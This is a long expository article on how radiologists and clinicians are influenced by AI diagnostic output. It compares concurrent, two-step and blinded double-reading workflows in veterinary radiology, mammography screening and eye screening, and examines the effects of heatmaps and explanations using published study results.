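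Large errors by the AI are rare, so an average over all cases hides their effect. Yu and colleagues sorted the radiologists' judgments by how far the AI's probability was from the specialists'. In the 176,130 judgments where the AI was within 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100, seeing its prediction improved the radiologists' estimates by an average of 0.7 points. In the 371 where it was more than 80 points off, seeing its prediction made their estimates worse by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.4 to 24.3). A radiologist who starts near the truth and moves only a fifth of the way towards a prediction that is 85 points off ends up about 17 points off.

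Persuading readers to trust the AI more would not necessarily help. In the single-shadow example, the correct chance was 9%. A reader who treats the AI's flag as separate evidence but gives it a weight of 0.26 reaches about 16%. If she gave it full weight while still ignoring the overlap, she would reach 50%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows more generally that too little trust can compensate for double counting, and that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of a person who double counts.

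Bennouna also estimated both errors from ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbots raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the chatbots' information only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Correcting that weight would add about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o, the stronger of the two chatbots, and almost nothing for those using Llama-3.1-8b.

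## Seeing the AI's answer during the reading or after it

A hospital can't easily change how much weight a radiologist gives an AI's opinion, but it can choose when she sees it. In concurrent reading she sees it from the start, and in two-step reading she sees it only after recording her own judgment. Two-step reading is meant to make her examine the AI's answer instead of adopting it, because she has already committed to her own.

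### The two workflows, screen by screen

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, built both workflows for an experiment with radiologists who read animal X-rays for Mars, a pet healthcare company. In the concurrent version, the radiologist sees a dog's X-ray on the left of the screen and, beside it, a box for each of 33 possible findings. In each box, she estimates how likely the finding is, answers yes or no, and says whether she would want a colleague's opinion. The estimate starts at 0% and the answer at "no". The box also shows the AI's confidence that the finding is present, with a red triangle next to the finding's name if that confidence is 60% or more. When she has finished, she moves on to the next dog and can't go back.

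The two-step version starts with the same screen, without the AI's numbers and triangles. The radiologist fills in the boxes and clicks a button, and the AI's output appears. She can then change any answer before moving on.

In concurrent reading, the reader records only one answer per case, which may be her own, the AI's or a blend. In two-step reading, she also records an answer before seeing the AI's. Comparing her two answers shows how seeing the AI's answer affected hers.

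| Reader's first answer | AI's answer | Reader's final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the reader |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reader caught the AI's error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the reader |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reader ignored good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both failed, probably because the case was hard |

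The top and bottom rows differ only in the first column, so records of concurrent reading alone cannot distinguish errors caused by the AI's influence from errors on cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the AI.

The first answer in two-step reading is also a better baseline than one from a separate session. The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues made their unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones, so ordinary inconsistency explains some of the changes. In two-step reading, usually a few minutes at most pass between the two answers, although a second look can change an answer even without AI. However, a reader who knows that the AI's opinion is one click away may record a hasty first answer, which would make the baseline less reliable.

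In its guidance to makers of CAD software, the FDA makes the same distinction between output shown after an ordinary reading (sequential or second-reader use) and output available during the reading (concurrent use). A trial of one mode is weak evidence about the other, because the reader sees the software's mistakes at a different point in her reasoning.

### Why the first answer does not settle the last one

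In two-step reading, the reader can still give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Sometimes she should change her mind when the AI disagrees, but she usually isn't told why it disagrees. She is most likely to defer to the AI on hard cases, where it is also wrong more often.

A reader who answers before seeing the AI's output is drawn to keep her own first answer. Fogliato and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, partly because they look for evidence that supports it and have already put work into it. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much as returning to an interrupted task does. Two-step reading could therefore protect readers from the AI's errors but also deprive them of its help.

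Fogliato and colleagues reported that earlier experiments with laypeople had given mixed results. One found slightly better predictions when people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, another found less reliance on wrong advice, and a third found no difference between the two orders. The team wanted to know what experts would do in their everyday work.

### Veterinary radiologists in both workflows

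Nineteen radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, each read 40 X-rays and judged 33 findings on each. Eleven used the concurrent version and eight the two-step version. The researchers chose many of the X-rays because experts had disagreed on them. They counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, and only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings met that standard.

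| | Concurrent reading (11 readers) | Two-step reading (8 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Share of the AI's flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Share of unflagged findings that readers reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the more reliable findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the more reliable findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

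The "more reliable" findings are those on which the lead radiologist expected experts to disagree least, so the panel's verdict is most trustworthy for them. Readers who saw the AI's answer during the reading did a little better when the AI was right and a little worse when it was wrong.

The AI alone was 94% accurate on all findings, better than either group, but concurrent reading gained little from it. On the more reliable findings, concurrent readers had an advantage of 2 points when the AI was right and a disadvantage of 4 points when it was wrong, so concurrent reading should come out ahead as long as the AI is wrong less than a third of the time. The AI was wrong on 6% of all findings, and concurrent reading did come out ahead, but the gain was small because the advantage was only 2 points when the AI was right.

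The best evidence that the flags themselves swayed readers comes from the 60% threshold. Findings that the AI scores at 59% and 61% are almost the same, but only the second gets a red triangle, so a sudden jump at 60% in how often readers report findings is probably due to the triangle. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for concurrent readers and 11 for two-step readers.

The two-step group's 11-point jump is surprising, because its members rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles. They accepted 47 flagged findings that they had initially passed over, about 4% of all the flags they saw. Some of the jump probably comes from which findings happened to fall on either side of the line. The concurrent readers judged the same findings, so their 24-point jump would include this too. The 13-point difference between the groups is a fairer estimate of the effect of seeing the triangles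 during the reading rather than after it.

The flags mattered mainly for findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged one of these, concurrent readers reported it 76% of the time, compared with 65% for two-step readers. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that readers put more effort into the critical ones. The gap was also concentrated in findings on which experts often disagree, where a reader has less reason to trust her own view. These comparisons are less reliable because the researchers chose them after seeing the main results.

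All of these differences come from comparing small groups of different people, so a couple of unusually independent readers among the eight could have produced much of the gap. The researchers also set their significance threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The difference between 71% and 65% had a p-value of 0.07, which is significant only by the looser standard. The evidence for the difference in the jump at the threshold is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.01. The 4-point difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong is about the size of its margin of error.

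### Good advice that two-step readers ignored

The eight two-step readers made 10,560 judgments and revised 70, about 5% of the judgments on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the 70, they accepted a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding it had not flagged.

The readers should have withdrawn many more unflagged findings. Going by the published percentages, the eight readers ended up reporting an unflagged finding about 750 times. The AI had missed only about 16 of the 91 findings that the panel considered present, so at most about 130 of those reports could have been right by the panel's standard, and at least four in five were false alarms. Some may be defensible, since the X-rays were chosen to divide experts, but readers who gave weight to the absence of an AI flag would have reconsidered more than 18 of them.

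Because the two-step readers changed so few answers, their final answers are close to what they would have said without any AI and serve as a rough baseline for the concurrent group. Where the AI was wrong on the more reliable findings, two-step readers were wrong 34% of the time and concurrent readers 38%, which puts the AI's influence at about 4 percentage points. Findings that were hard for both the AI and the readers had a much larger effect, because the two-step readers were wrong only 6% of the time where the AI was right.

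Two-step readers said the AI was useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% for concurrent readers, and they gave it lower ratings for speeding up their work. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI by reporting a critical finding it had not flagged. They wanted one 9% of the time, compared with 22% for concurrent readers. These rates varied a lot between readers, and some never asked for a second opinion.

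Radiologists reading breast ultrasound behaved similarly in an experiment by Barinov and colleagues. According to Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?*, three radiologists read 500 images, and their readings stayed significantly closer to their unaided ones when they saw the software's opinion afterwards than when it was on screen from the start. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Barinov worked for Koios, which makes such software and has a reason to prefer showing its opinion from the start if the product has little effect when the opinion comes afterwards.

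Readers also agreed more with one another in concurrent reading, both in Barinov's experiment and among the veterinary radiologists. Hospitals may welcome this, since a patient's diagnosis should not depend on who reads the scan. But readers who have seen the same AI output will agree more even when it is wrong, so a second concurrent reader's agreement is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it seems.

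In two-step reading, people sometimes change their first answers after seeing the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants, some of them students, interpreted radiographic images and then saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most affected the AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained about as much (13.0 points) but lost twice as much (9.6). On these figures, showing the AI's answer after the first judgment would help students overall unless the AI was wrong more than about 58% of the time. A second look without AI might have produced some of the gain.

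### Wrong grades shown before or after a first reading

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested showing radiologists the AI's answer during the reading and after it. From March to June 2024, six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms without AI, with an AI's suggested grade on a scale like BI-RADS, and with the grade plus a heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart.

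According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's grades by one category, which made them wrong but believable. The radiologists saw the grade before making a decision in some cases and after recording a first reading in others.

| Altered grades only | AI's grade shown first: reader followed it | AI's grade shown second: reader dropped a correct first reading |
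|---|---|---|
| Grade alone | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| Grade with heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The 36.1% and 33.9% rates count different things, so their closeness doesn't show that asking for a first reading makes almost no difference. When readers saw the altered grade first, some who gave the same grade would have chosen it anyway, because radiologists often differ by one category. The 36.1% therefore includes errors that readers would have made alone. When readers saw the altered grade second, the 33.9% includes only those who had been right and then changed their minds, so the AI's grade probably caused most of those errors. Readers who were wrong from the start aren't counted in the 33.9%, although they are still among the 180.

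The comparison between the two orders depends on how readers would have graded without AI. Suppose they would have chosen the correct grade 80% of the time and the altered grade 10% of the time. When the AI came first, about 18 of the 65 errors would have happened anyway, so the AI raised the error rate by roughly 26 percentage points. When it came second, only 144 of the 180 first readings would have been correct, and readers abandoned 61 of those, or 42%. On these assumptions, two-step reading looks worse than concurrent reading. If readers rarely chose the altered grade on their own and nearly always started with the correct one, the two orders would look about equal. A proper comparison needs each reader's final errors on the altered cases in both orders and in the unaided session.

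Pesapane and colleagues call the errors in the two-step cases anchoring bias. Anchoring, as Tversky and Kahneman used the term, would have kept readers too close to their own first grade. These readers gave up a correct first grade for a wrong one that came later, which is better described as automation bias.

In the veterinary experiment, eight radiologists changed 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, while the breast radiologists dropped a correct reading in a third of the altered cases. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this gap. Moving a grade by one category is a small change, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes or a no in one of 33 boxes. Half the women in the mammogram set had cancer, which makes it riskier to dismiss a higher grade, and the AI's altered grades were designed to be plausible.

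Less experienced radiologists followed the altered grades 41.7% of the time when the grade came first and 38.3% when it came second, compared with 30.0% and 28.3% for the most experienced group. Each group had only two people and 60 altered cases in each order, so the difference between 41.7% and 30.0% is 25 errors versus 18. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons.

### Did the heatmaps halve the errors?

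The raw error counts fall by half with heatmaps, but the researchers' statistical models give a smaller reduction. They estimate that heatmaps multiplied the odds of error by 0.56 when the AI's grade came first and by 0.61 when it came second. Applied to the error rates without heatmaps, 36.1% and 33.9%, these ratios give about 24% in both orders, a reduction of about a third. The raw counts would give odds ratios of about 0.4.

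The order of the sessions is another problem. AuntMinnieEurope describes three "sequential conditions" and lists the heatmap session last. If every radiologist followed that order, each had seen the 200 mammograms twice and worked with an AI that was often wrong before the heatmaps appeared. Some of the improvement could then come from practice, memory of the images or growing distrust of the AI. The month between sessions reduces the effect of memory but not distrust. Giving half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third would have separated these effects from the effect of the heatmaps.

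The heatmaps may also have exposed the altered grades in a way that would not happen in practice. The researchers changed the grade, but the heatmap presumably still showed the basis for the AI's original grade. A reader who sees a raised grade next to a map that highlights nothing unusual has good reason to doubt the grade. When an AI makes a real mistake, the map comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look justified.

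In a separate commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane also warns that such a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. His experiment is weak support for that advice, since readers who went first still gave up many correct answers. It may be better support for his suggestion that radiologists write a line each time they and the AI disagree and one of them prevails, so that after a year a department would know where its software tends to fail.

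With heatmaps, the radiologists' accuracy on the unaltered grades was 90.1%, compared with 86.2% unaided, so the AI also helped when its grades had not been altered. The experiment's 30% error rate is far above what a hospital would accept, so the experiment can show that readers follow wrong grades in both orders, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

### Reading time

Two-step reading seems bound to take longer, because the reader finishes the case and then goes over it again. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, on CT scans. In three studies of second-reader mode, the software added an average of 78 seconds per scan to unaided readings of roughly 135 to 235 seconds. In two studies of concurrent mode, it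 saved an average of 11 seconds.

Neither result was statistically significant. The uncertainty range around the 78 seconds runs from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. The range for concurrent mode extends more than seven minutes in each direction, which is too wide to show whether it saves or adds time. Singh and colleagues left out one second-reader study because its unaided readings took nearly ten minutes each. The concurrent figure pools two studies, and the second-reader figure pools the same two plus a third, so part of the difference between the figures could come from the third study's scans, software or readers.

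The veterinary radiologists in two-step reading took about as long as those in concurrent reading, with a median of 139 seconds per X-ray against 152 and an average of 191 against 189. Both groups used AI, so this result doesn't conflict with the lung studies. The two-step readers often spent very little time on the AI's output once it appeared. If a hospital adopts two-step reading and sees no loss of speed, its radiologists might be clicking through the second step.

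### Limits on changing the first answer

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of this design, called linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror, who led the fingerprint experiments, helped develop. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down the features she sees before she looks at the suspect's print. She must document any later change to her first analysis. If she saw the suspect's clear print first, she might then see its features in a smudged mark.

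A fingerprint examiner who sees the suspect's print second still needs it to make any comparison, whereas a radiologist can finish her reading without the AI's output. But in both settings, a first judgment protects against influence only if reviewers have to explain why they abandoned it.

The CAD procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied has a simpler limit of this kind. Readers may not withdraw a recall, though they can still accept a false mark. The same rule would have blocked the veterinary radiologists' 18 withdrawals and allowed their 47 additions. Most of the 18 withdrawals were probably improvements, since most of the unflagged findings these readers reported were false alarms. A cancer screening programme might accept losing such improvements, because a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test.

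## Two separate readings, and what happens when they are compared

In two-step reading, a radiologist can still give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Blinded double reading prevents this, because the radiologist's and the AI's judgments are both final before anyone compares them. If the radiologist and the AI both classify the mammogram as normal, the woman gets a normal result. If both classify it as suspicious, many programmes recall her without further discussion. If their classifications differ, the case goes to arbitration.

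Keeping the readings apart removes influence at this stage but leaves shared difficulty. In the invented example used earlier, blinded double reading would sort the 1,000 cancers like this:

| | AI finds the cancer | AI misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist finds it | 790, recalled | 60, sent to arbitration |
| Radiologist misses it | 110, sent to arbitration | 40, nobody looks again |

The arbiter gets a chance to save 170 cancers. The other 40 sit among the normal results, where nothing distinguishes them from healthy women. If the arbiter wrongly dismisses a share d of the cancers she sees, the programme misses:

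40 + 170 × d

With the AI's output on screen, the same radiologist missed 130 cancers. Blinded double reading therefore finds more cancers as long as the arbiter dismisses fewer than 90 of the 170, or about 53%. If she dismissed a fifth of them, the total missed would be 74. Keeping dismissals that low is harder than it sounds, because most of the cases she sees are false alarms and her main job is to dismiss those.

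### Human second readers who can see the first opinion

Screening programmes compared blinded and non-blinded second reading by radiologists before AI took either role. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom its two readers disagreed. The programme hid the first reader's decision from the second reader in alternate months and showed it in the others. Hiding the decision raised sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1% and lowered interval cancers from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%, because readers who judged separately disagreed more often.

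The Dutch researchers had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively. With arbitration, sensitivity was 76% for blinded reading and 72.7% for non-blinded reading, so the advantage of blinding shrank from about eight points to about three. The readers had disagreed on the extra cancers that blinding revealed, and the arbiter dismissed some of them.

Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, all of which used arbitration. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion (blinded reading). When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. The difference matters because cases usually skip arbitration when both readers recall the woman. With non-blinded reading, the centres recalled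 4.16% of women after arbitration, and 20.6% of those recalled had cancer. With blinded reading, they recalled 3.96%, of whom 22.1% had cancer.

A first reader's decision not to recall a woman seemed to have no effect on the second reader, who then recalled about 2.3% of these women whether or not the decision was visible. Almost all of them were healthy, so this average could hide missed cancers among the few who were not, but the cancer counts show no sign of that. Cancers that the programme found even though the first reader had not recalled the woman came to 7.6 per 10,000 women with blinded reading and 7.9 with non-blinded reading. These second readers seem to have copied a colleague's decision to recall more than a decision not to, whereas Taib and colleagues found the reverse with an AI's marks.

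The English data are observational, and part of the difference must have another cause. First readers also recalled fewer women at times when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although they read before there was another opinion to see. The recall rate was still lower with blinding in the six centres that used both methods. Neither overall cancer detection nor sensitivity differed significantly.

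Non-blinded reading is still common. Of the five UK screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), four let the second reader see the first opinion. If an AI replaced the first reader in such a service and nobody changed the settings, every radiologist there would be doing concurrent reading.

### An AI as one of the separate readers

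*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and neither radiologist saw the other's decision or the AI's. If any of the three found it abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

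Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have led to.

| Readers | Cases sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With the AI in place of the second radiologist, screening would have found 11 more cancers and recalled 73 fewer women. The net gain of 11 comes from 19 cancers that only the AI flagged, minus eight that only the second radiologist flagged.

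Discussions would have risen by 21%, because the AI and the radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists did. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that, for every 100,000 women, the hospital would need 100,000 fewer readings and 1,562 more discussions. Even if a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, this would save a lot of time.

How much arbitration increases depends on the programme's rules and the AI's threshold. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated using an AI as the second reader on 275,900 mammograms. The arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but human workload still fell by 30% to 45%.

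Lunit, which makes the AI, paid some of the hospital's costs and had paid speaker fees to one of the researchers. The comparison of cancers found relies on biopsies, which leaves little room for a funder to influence it. A more serious limit is that all three readers gave 49,579 women a normal result and these women had no further tests, so the trial could not count the cancers that all three missed.

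### How arbiters treat flags that only the AI raised

The first readings in ScreenTrustCAD were blinded, but the discussions were not. The two radiologists who decided on recall could see who had flagged the case, the AI's score and an outline of any region the AI had marked as suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with the AI's results hidden until the consensus meeting. Radiologists can therefore still be influenced at this stage, and may accept the AI's mistakes or dismiss its correct flags.

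In March 2025, Dembrower's team published a later analysis of the Stockholm trial in *Radiology*, comparing how the arbiters treated flags from different readers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share the arbiters recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
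| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The arbiters recalled women flagged by one radiologist alone three times as often as women flagged by the AI alone. Yet the women flagged by the AI alone were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with cancer (1.0% against 0.5%). The arbiters also recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, although only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. Judging by these figures, they gave the AI's opinion too little weight, both when it flagged a woman and when it did not.

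The nature of the AI's flags may explain part of this. They may have been a mixture of a few fairly clear cancers and many marks that any radiologist could dismiss at once. Arbiters who treated every reader's flags alike would then recall few of the patients flagged by the AI, but many of those recalled would have cancer. The researchers say that the low recall may reflect less obvious signs in the images and not mistrust. They also point out that two colleagues had already cleared every case flagged only by the AI, which probably made the arbiters more likely to dismiss it. In a service with one radiologist and an AI, only one person would have cleared it.

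The arbiters dismissed AI-only flags for roughly 1,800 women, and nobody yet knew how many of those women had cancer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could check this for a different group of women in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, because they used old mammograms with more than three years of follow-up. Their study covered 45,602 women from two London screening centres. An AI made by Google, where several of the researchers work, replaced the original second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from both the original human pairing and the new human-AI pairing, following each centre's usual rules.

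They could tell which opinion was the AI's, because its boxes were on the images and the human reader's opinion was on paper.

After arbitration, a human reader paired with the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2%, against 48.0% for two human readers, and specificity was also about the same. Both sensitivities are low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. The AI had seemed most promising on these later cancers. Of the 371 women who had them, either the AI or its human partner had recalled about 124 before arbitration, while at least one of the two human readers had recalled about 51. The arbiters kept 31 of the recalls made with the AI, or a quarter, and 21 of those made without it, or about two-fifths.

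Altogether the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Experts had marked the tumour's position for 84 of them, so the AI's boxes could be checked against those marks.

- For 24 women, the AI had boxed the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had boxed the cancer and also some healthy tissue.
- For four women with more than one cancer, it had found one of them.
- For 36, every box was in the wrong place.

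Dismissing a box drawn around healthy tissue is hardly an error of judgment, even if the woman has a tumour elsewhere. Excluding those cases leaves 48 women for whom the AI had pointed to a cancer and the arbiters disagreed. The arbiters also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls. Only about one arbitrated case in 15 involved cancer, and 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications. A reader who has just dismissed many harmless calcifications has some reason to doubt the next one the AI flags.

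The prospective GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), had a similar outcome. When an AI sent 1,345 extra cases to arbitration, the arbiters recalled 55 women, or 4%, and found 11 cancers. They handled about nine in ten cases at least as fast as an ordinary reading, and dismissed more than half after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not take into account. Quick dismissal may be efficient when an AI raises so many false alarms, but without follow-up of the dismissed women, we don't know how many cancers the arbiters missed.

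### A second reader who sees the first reader's marks

In some proposals there is no arbiter, and the second reader sees the first reader's marks and makes the final decision. The Strasbourg study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this design with either an AI or a radiologist as the first reader, and randomised whether the second reader knew which. One co-author works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

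The set contained mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and the AI served as first readers, and four other radiologists each read all 220 cases as second readers. They could accept a mark, dismiss it or add their own. So that nobody could guess the source, all marks appeared as plain boxes. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and it ended up with a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The radiologists who read first averaged 84.3% and 84.5%. (The abstract gives higher specificity for the AI, but the body of the paper reports that figure as the final result after a second reader had reviewed the AI's marks.)

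The paper counts the outcomes by breast, across all four second readers.

| First reader | Second reader then got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Missed the cancer | 32 of 52 (62%) |
| Found the cancer | 13 of 316 (4%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 201 of 394 (51%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 55 of 998 (6%) |

As in the wrong-grade experiment in mammography, the gap between 62% and 4% doesn't separate the first reader's influence from the difficulty of the cancers, because every second reader saw the first reader's marks. The radiologists who read first missed about 16% of all cancers on average. If the second readers, working blind, would also have missed only 16% of these 52, influence would account for 46 points of the 62%. If the cancers were so faint that the second readers would have missed 62% anyway, influence would account for none of it. The data are consistent with any value from 0 to 46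 points.

The AI had flagged all 13 of the cancers that second readers wrongly dismissed, and a radiologist had flagged none of them. Final sensitivity was 90.7% when a radiologist read first and 85.2% when the AI did. The AI read first in about half the readings, so keeping those 13 cancers would have raised the AI-first sensitivity to roughly 92%. Second readers were more willing to reject the AI's findings, which helped them catch its errors but also led them to dismiss these cancers.

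Knowing who had read first seemed to help second readers, who corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases with that knowledge and 13.6% without it. These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, and they look low because they include cases the first reader got right. Counted by breast, second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors, or 48%. Disclosure may have helped because second readers had read a summary of the AI's typical mistakes beforehand, and could use it only if they knew whose marks they were looking at.

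### Errors that never reach arbitration

A blinded study can show how much difficulty readers share when none of them has seen another's answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists labelled every photograph without seeing the AI's output or, at first, one another's labels. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the AI and one specialist had read each photograph and another specialist had settled their disagreements. Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

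With stored labels, this procedure amounts to a majority vote, so it corrects the AI's false alarms and missed cases only when both specialists read the eye correctly. The ranges below depend on which two specialists vote.

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration (damage to the central retina) | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (damage from diabetes) | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
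| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |

Arbitration removed most of the false alarms but recovered at most 30% of the missed cases of macular degeneration. The AI's answer could not have influenced the specialists, because none of them saw it. At least one specialist failed to report the disease in the same eyes where the AI had missed it. The specialists also agreed less about macular degeneration than about any other disease, with one reporting it in 7.8% of photographs and another in 17.4%.

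The true number of shared misses is probably higher. When all three specialists agreed that an eye was healthy, the researchers took that as the correct answer. If all three had overlooked a disease, the eye was still labeled healthy, and an AI's correct detection would have been counted as a false alarm.

The same problem affects ScreenTrustCAD. The AI flagged 227 (91%) of the 250 cancers found through the two radiologists. If it had also flagged 91% of the cancers they missed, the 19 it found alone would be nearly all of them, and only about two would have escaped all three readers. But if double reading in Stockholm had the 73.8% sensitivity measured in the MASAI trial, these women had about 339 cancers, of which about 70 went undetected. Some of the 70 would be tumours that the arbiters dismissed or that no reader could have seen at the time. Even so, the estimate of two is far too low,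 because it rests on the assumption that cancers the radiologists missed were no harder for the AI than those they found.

In Warren and colleagues' long follow-up, the AI and the first human reader had both cleared about 247 of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, so those cases never went to an arbiter. With two human readers, the number was about 320. The AI shared fewer misses with a radiologist than a second radiologist did, although half of its flags on these later cancers were in the wrong place.

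A more sensitive AI can shrink this group. When Baek and colleagues lowered the AI's threshold for macular degeneration, sensitivity after arbitration rose from 85.4% to 94.0% with one pair of specialists. Specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%, and the specialists had more disagreements to settle.

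## Explanations, confidence scores, warnings and training

Blinded reading needs one person to judge every case without the AI's help and another to settle disagreements. Many services lack the staff for that, or want their radiologists to benefit from the AI as they read, so they leave its answer on screen and look for ways to make people use it more critically. They can explain the answer, make people think before accepting it, show how sure the AI is, or warn and train users.

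Lowering people's trust in the AI is not enough, because people who trust it less accept fewer of its errors but also fewer of its correct answers. In the break-even calculation, such a remedy should reduce l, the loss when the AI is wrong, without reducing g, the gain when it is right, so much that the balance gets worse. Few experiments report both l and g.

### Explanations

In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heatmap. If the AI calls a mammogram suspicious and the map highlights an ordinary blood vessel, the reader has a reason to reject the grade. This works only if she looks at the map and knows what a sensible one looks like, and if the map looks different when the AI is wrong.

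In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tested whether more explanation leads to better decisions. They asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts on 15 mammograms and showed them a suggested grade for each breast. The AI was a sham, as in the wrong-grade experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Eight of its 30 grades were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. One group could see only the suggested grade, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a bar chart of features that supposedly influenced the grade, such as the shape of a mass and the patient's age. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and made up the bar charts.

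Across the experiment, the radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The amount of explanation did not significantly affect their errors. They looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the charts had little chance to help. They opened the heatmap in 83% of cases, usually before they looked at the AI's grade.

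This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, three for explanations and four for another test, so each group had about 13 people. The comparison also covers all 30 grades, but a heatmap that helps people resist errors can do so only on the eight that the AI got wrong. If heatmaps cut errors by 18 percentage points on those eight, as the raw counts in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues suggest, a group's accuracy over all 30 grades would rise by about five points. With 13 people per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six or seven points.

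The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment, in which an AI's reasoning was visibly wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published the work in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three of which came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

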